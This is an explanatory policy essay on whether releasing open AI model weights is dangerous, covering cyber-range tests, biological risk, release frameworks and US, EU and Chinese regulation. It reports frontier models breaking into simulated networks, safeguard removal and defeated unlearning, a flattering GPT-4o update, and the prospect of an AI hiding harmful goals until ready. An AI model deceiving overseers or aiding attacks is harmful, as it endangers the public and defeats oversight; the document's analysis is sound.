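The model's most surprising result is that information can be dangerous. The table shows the calculated chance of disaster for two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 4.

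| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own skill | 8% |
| Both teams' skill | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's gains little by cutting precautions, because a small cut will rarely decide the race. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows that a small cut will decide it. But the order of the last two rows can reverse. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own skill and 42% when they also know their rival's, because a leader that can see it is far ahead cuts fewer precautions.

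The result on information has little to do with open weights in particular, since rivals can already measure a closed model through its API. The result on leads is more relevant, but the leading closed developers are mostly racing against one another, and the best open models are some months behind theirs. Open weights probably matter more if the leaders ever want to slow down together. During a year-long joint pause, open developers could catch up, and published weights would give more of them a good starting point.

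Openness seemed more dangerous before people knew how expensive frontier training would be. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open in 2016. He and others assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could become a frontier lab.

Openness might even make a race less dangerous. If developers expect to get the technology even if they lose, losing matters less to them, which the model represents as lower enmity (e). With a lead of 0.3, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. If openness halved both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay the same. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the model can't settle whether openness helps or harms.

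### Power and outside research

Supporters of open weights also fear what a few companies could do with AI that only they control. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights overall, thinks open weights could determine whether people own the AI they depend on or use it on a company's terms. Bostrom accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. But publishing weights spreads the power to use AI much more than the power to shape the next frontier model.

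The benefit to safety research is better documented. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. AISI has a team whose work partly depends on access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how filtering affects them. Spelda and Stritecky argue for wider participation because closed, commercial development leaves a company to judge the safety of its own product.

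Attackers can study open models too. Bengio and colleagues note that they may use one to find weaknesses in similar closed models without giving the provider a chance to notice the attempts. Much of the research would also be possible with models well below the frontier. The research is therefore a strong reason to publish some capable models, but a weaker reason to publish every one.

### Does the lag give enough warning?

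Alexander argues for waiting because governments hate to pay for preventing a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. He therefore thinks campaigning in advance is worthwhile only if the first harm would come too late to serve as a warning. He believes this is true of takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of hacking. If criminals use open weights to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects a panic and a ban long before the internet collapses. Because open models lag behind closed ones, the makers of closed models also have about six months to see what is coming.

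AISI's tests show how much can change in that time. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, weak defences and a planted 32-step attack route that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it less than four months later, in July, in 1 of 10 attempts, but by then the best closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

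AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

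The attack was also more inventive than any in AISI's earlier tests. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to check them and built their own tools, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. But the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but added that the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

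All of this concerns closed models, and open ones may take longer to follow. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4–7 months behind in cybersecurity. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, an open-weight model could then solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't make this prediction, and it cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps. In a test where models tried to turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, Kimi K3 was far more persistent than earlier open models but solved nothing in the hardest set.

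The low price of open-weight models partly makes up for their weaker ability, because an attacker can try more often. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far in each attempt.

### How gradual would the harm be?

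Alexander expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, which would leave time to react. AISI's estimates offer a rough check. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If attacks became more effective at the same rate, going from 2 to 1,000 times would take about nine more doublings, or three and a half years, which would leave plenty of time to react.

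This calculation may be too optimistic. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months per doubling, and later models beat the newer trend as well. Harm can also grow faster than ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 52%, about 15 times as often.

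A larger problem for Alexander's argument is that a ban can't undo the release that prompted it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined criminals will keep their copies. The ban would limit only future models, which is acceptable if the first harmful models do damage that people can tolerate and repair, as with most hacking. The ban would also have to reach developers in China, who publish the strongest open-weight models. China might give some help, since it proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

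### Can defenders use the interval?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

Most organisations fix flaws too slowly to make full use of the lag of 4–7 months, or roughly 120–210 days. The NCSC advises them to fix vulnerabilities within hours, yet the study mentioned earlier found that organisations took 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in their outside components. At that pace, more than half of the flaws would remain when an open model able to exploit them arrived. Some old equipment will never get a fix, so the NCSC wants organisations to take it offline.

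Filters on closed models can also block defenders, as happened to Hugging Face. A small firm without special access may get its first real chance to use such a model when the weights are released, at the same time as attackers.

### Biological attacks

Alexander is less worried about biological attacks than many people are, because those who attempt them are usually bad at it. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum are also hard to use on a large scale. He expects the first AI-assisted attack to be a slightly deadlier version of a failed plot, and he expects governments to act after it.

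Alexander himself acknowledges the best objection, which is that such attacks are so rare that there may be none while AI is only slightly helpful. If people make one serious attempt every two years on average, the chance of at least one in a given six months is 22%, so there would probably be no warning in that time. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance would rise to 63%, still leaving a 37% chance of no warning.

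The median is also a poor guide to this danger because a disease that spreads from person to person could make a single attack far worse than all the earlier ones together, and the first successful attack might be catastrophic. Amodei warned that defences can take years to prepare. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase that advantage. They list measures that would help whatever happens to open weights, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for outbreaks.

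Tests of AI models measure knowledge much better than the ability to carry out an attack. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it is far from proof that the models would help, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Even so, the argument for waiting is much weaker here than for hacking, because reacting late could allow so much harm.

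### Faults that spread

Open weights can also make AI more stable by protecting users from faulty updates, but they make faults in a released model harder to remove. In April 2025 OpenAI released a central update to GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI removed the fault by restoring the previous version. A downloaded model changes only if its user changes it, so a developer's update can't suddenly break it. But if gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, had contained a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the downloaded copies, and every model that people had built on it might have inherited the fault.

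The case that open weights destabilise AI therefore varies a great deal with what one means by the word.

| Sense of "destabilise" | Do open weights make it worse? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: abusive images | Yes | Incidents |
| Misuse: hacking | Probably, and more so as open models improve | Mostly tests; the incidents rarely show what open weights added |
| Misuse: biological attacks | Possibly, with the worst outcome and the least warning | Tests of knowledge, and argument |
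| Racing that cuts safety work | Unclear, since openness may narrow leads but also make losing matter less | Argument and a mathematical model |
| Too little time to prepare | Yes for slow organisations; less so for those that can use closed models early | Tests of AI models, and records of how slowly organisations fix flaws |
| Faults that spread | Sudden ones less, lingering ones more | One incident with a closed model, and argument |

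## How should a developer or government decide on releasing weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them next year, but one that publishes them can never take them back. When the risks are unclear, that is a reason to wait, though waiting also has a cost, because people who could have used the model go without it. The decision comes down to five questions, which are easiest to answer in this order:

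1. What could the model do after somebody has tried hard to make it dangerous?
2. How much of that can people already do with other models and tools?
3. Which defences would limit the harm, and when will they be ready?
4. Which benefits need the weights, and which would an API provide?
5. If the release goes badly, who can still do something about it?

A developer can often end the assessment early. If experts try to make the model dangerous and fail, or if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, the remaining questions hardly matter.

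### Answering them in practice

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current guidance. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and so has weights of its own to publish. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Its categories of user are ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with about as much money and expertise as the model's developer. A release reaches all of them at once, and only one capable team has to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can then download its version.

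Tests on a small model can also be a poor guide to the risks of a larger one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

The amount of testing should depend on how a model compares with what people can already get. Under the framework, a model needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit if it would exceed the best closed models, standard tests if it would match them, and light checks if it is well below them. Developers following the framework should also retest a model after any important change, such as giving it new tools.

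The decision to release a model's weights can change as defences are put in place. A model could be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, if companies that make synthetic DNA have started checking their orders by then. The developer therefore needs a realistic date for when each defence will be ready, and shouldn't count any defence that nobody has paid for.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes some useful examples of the benefits of open weights from a November 2026 congressional report. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". These firms wanted to change the model, which usually requires having the weights. The report also says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.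 A firm that wants only cheap answers can get them through an API, but the price may stay low only because several hosts have the same weights.

After a release, hosting sites can remove dangerous versions, cloud companies can check who is renting their chips, and software makers can fix the flaws that attackers are using. The developer can do little except publish a warning and a better model. If nobody could limit a kind of harm afterwards, the tests before release have to be stricter.

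### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer could publish a model at month 6. A rival will publish an equivalent one at month 8, and defences against the main kind of misuse will be ready at month 12. The developer's release adds harm only until the rival publishes or the defences are ready, whichever comes first, so it adds 2 months of harm. Without the rival, it would add 6 months.

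Suppose the model brings benefits worth $10 million a month until something better replaces it at month 18, and misuse costs $15 million a month until the defences are ready. If a rival releases its model at month 8, releasing earlier adds only 2 months of benefit and 2 months of harm, since people could use the rival's model from then on. This seems to weaken the common argument that there is no point in holding back what someone else will publish anyway.

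| Release date | With the rival | Without the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 2 months of benefit and 2 of harm: −$10 million | 12 months of benefit and 6 of harm: +$30 million |
| Month 12 | Nothing added: $0 | 6 months of benefit and none of harm: +$60 million |

Waiting is better by $10 million with the rival and by $30 million without it. If misuse cost only $5 million a month, publishing at month 6 would be better by the same two amounts. The rival changes the size of the advantage, but which date is better depends on whether a month of access does more good than harm while the defences are missing.

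The argument about rivals can also trap developers. If two developers both plan to publish at month 8 because each expects the other to, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no harm. But together they cause 4 months of harm that they could have avoided by both waiting until month 12. Neither can prevent this alone, which is a good reason for an agreement or rule that binds both.

An early release might help defenders finish sooner. If publishing at month 6 brought the defences forward from month 12 to month 10, misuse would last from month 6 to month 10 instead of from month 8 to month 12. Both periods are 4 months long, so the early release would add no harm overall. This is the most favourable case for open weights, and it holds only if defenders learn more from having the weights two months early than they could have learned through an API.

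In the example, harm accrues at a steady monthly rate. That is a reasonable assumption for fraud and most hacking, but not for a pandemic, where two months of exposure could be enough for a disaster that no later defence would undo. The developer can still multiply the small probability of such a disaster by the enormous harm it would do, but the result will depend almost entirely on that probability, which nobody knows.

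### Options between open and closed

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone gets all the benefits at once | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delayed release | Defenders get time to prepare | The time is wasted if a rival publishes first or defenders do nothing |
| Staged access | Selected testers find problems while the developer can still fix them | Outsiders who aren't selected have to wait |
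| Smaller model | People can run it privately and cheaply | It doesn't help people who need the best model |
| Filtered training data | The protection survives more tampering than trained refusals do | It works poorly for hacking, and the developer must choose it before training |
| Licence terms | They bind large companies that can be sued | Criminals ignore them |

A developer can combine these, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could reverse every stage before the last. The praise for this release comes from a framework that Z.ai helped write, so an outside assessment of what the stages uncovered would be more convincing.

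The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the model poses an acceptable risk even without safeguards, and the developer can release it in full. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage or restrict the release, and in the red zone, suspend it. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from an earlier framework, but they leave the size of the extra margin needed for open weights to "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could easily put the same model in different zones.

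They also leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. That is debatable. If a model turned out to have harmful goals of its own, its developer would want to withdraw it but could not recall weights that others had already downloaded.

Some methods of making open weights safer are still experimental. Developers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated such methods. A more promising approach is to train the dangerous abilities into a separate module that the developer can leave out of the published version, though so far researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

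Licence terms often disappear in practice. When people modify a model and upload the result, the new version may not carry the original restrictions.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 NTIA report

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

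But in August, six months into OpenAI's wait, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By waiting another three months, OpenAI withheld little that people couldn't get elsewhere.

The full GPT-2 model did no great damage, and critics of AI safety warnings often cite it as a false alarm. But OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure delaying the release was necessary, and a harmless outcome after a cautious release can't show that the caution was pointless. Supporters of staged release can fairly cite GPT-2 as evidence that a developer can learn something useful between stages. Neither side can infer much from it about when to release a model today. Two graduates can't copy a frontier model for $50,000, which makes delay more useful, but several well-funded companies are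 only months behind, which reduces the benefit.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. It found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* gives only half of the conclusion, that the risk was not great enough to justify restrictions. Citing the report as permanent clearance for open weights misuses it, particularly as the best open models have since improved greatly. The NTIA's assessment of the evidence is now more dated than its advice to keep monitoring.

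### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), because some American officials were considering restrictions on open weights. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many signatories host open models, build products on them or sell the chips that run them.

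The letter's main historical lesson is that open source software became the basis of most of the internet, despite doubts that software could advance without tight company control. This is accurate and supports the claims about competition and customer choice quite well. The letter also says that open source showed transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and suggests that the same may be true of AI. The history is much less helpful here, because studies of software found no clear security advantage for open code, and what advantage it has comes from people reading and repairing it, which they can't do with weights.

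Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign. In its statement, Anthropic denies ever calling for a ban. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

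Amodei also says that such testing would only work if it were global, so China would have to agree to it. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

He claims that defences against a new virus take years, and his example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The example supports his claim because, although regulators approved the first vaccines for emergency use within a year, manufacturing and delivering enough doses for the world took much longer. It does not show whether a model could help someone make such a virus.

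Critics suspect a commercial motive behind calls for greater scrutiny of open weights. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Equal tests would be harder for open models to pass, because a fair test has to include what people could do after removing the safeguards. If the extra risk is real, it is a good reason for the tests, but they would also benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would leave other countries to lead in open models.

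### What the US government tests

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating voluntary government tests for the most advanced models. On 4 August, officials told AI companies in a closed meeting that open-weight models would be exempt. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models might still face review later if their abilities increased sharply. The government had not published the rules, so these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

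For closed models, the tests are not entirely voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until the administration approved a broad launch in July. The government can therefore delay a closed model, which its developer could withdraw within hours, but it doesn't ask to see open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The order of questions above implies that open-weight models need review more.

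One argument for the exemption is that American officials can't make a Chinese developer submit a model, and testing only American open models would put those models at a disadvantage. Another is that government testers can download published weights without asking anyone, as they did with Kimi K3, although by then it is too late to prevent the release. A voluntary test for American developers would still be useful, because a company that found a serious problem could postpone publication.

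The administration has shown little interest in stricter rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked for a permanent testing law, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. They complained that American models faced opaque restrictions while Chinese ones looked cheaper and more predictable.

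Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories included Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights. Auditors can examine a company before it publishes a model, so audits, unlike monitoring, work as well for open weights as for closed ones.

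### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
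| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

For open weights, the power to block a model matters only if the government can use it before publication. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would provide that power most directly. The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before deployment, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is more than twice the 4–7 months by which open models trail the best closed ones, so open models could match today's best closed models before the measures apply. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report each new model's abilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). If a developer can publish the report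 and the weights on the same day, nobody has time to act on the report before the weights are public.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Courts would then have to decide whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has retrained it. If they decide it does, few companies will publish powerful weights, but otherwise liability will do little to discourage careless releases.

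A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded, but a company that gives its weights away may earn too little to be covered, so the bill would mostly affect closed models.

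Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave Congress a mandate to address AI, but say it is unclear what form this will take.

### Europe's exemption for open models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and supply to customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

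The exemption has two important limits. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require large users to negotiate separate terms, so Kimi's licence would probably not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

That threshold can miss strong models such as DeepSeek-V3, the basis of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, but this isn't automatic.

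Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because an open model is difficult to monitor after release, the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning users. Someone who modifies a model heavily enough can become legally responsible for the new version. This is sensible because only that person could have tested it, but the rule will do little about anonymous uploads.

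### China has not decided

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so China's choices matter more than anyone else's. Many people took Xi Jinping's call for "open source and openness" in a July 2026 speech as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the speech's next point was about security and control. He concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't worked out how to balance them.

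The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considers the risks of recent releases acceptable. According to Webster, China's gains include influence abroad, customers for its cloud companies and pressure on expensive American rivals. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. If so, China and the United States may eventually share a reason for restraint, but perhaps only after an open model has caused some damage.

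China's formal guidance on this is mild for now. According to Tse and colleagues, the country's cybersecurity standards committee asks developers and open source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and state which uses they prohibit.

### What export controls can still reach

Export controls can stop an American company from sending something abroad, but they do little to restrict a file that anyone can download. The US government recognised this in January 2025, when it exempted published weights from a new rule controlling exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May. Extending controls to publication would probably revive the dispute over encryption code, in which the courts never finally decided whether the export rules violated free speech.

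*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is the supply of advanced chips. Restricting it makes the next model harder to train and limits how many copies of a large published model a hostile government can run. It does much less against a criminal who needs one copy for a few hours and can rent the chips. Some chips also get past the controls. Officials have accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, and Anthropic describes smuggling as rampant.

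Governments can also act against the companies that publish weights. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, and the treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says a listing would have effectively barred American companies from using the developers' models without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, so it isn't clear that downloading a free file would break the rules. American hosts might still drop a model because of a legal threat, which would inconvenience many legitimate users, though people who already had the weights could keep running them.
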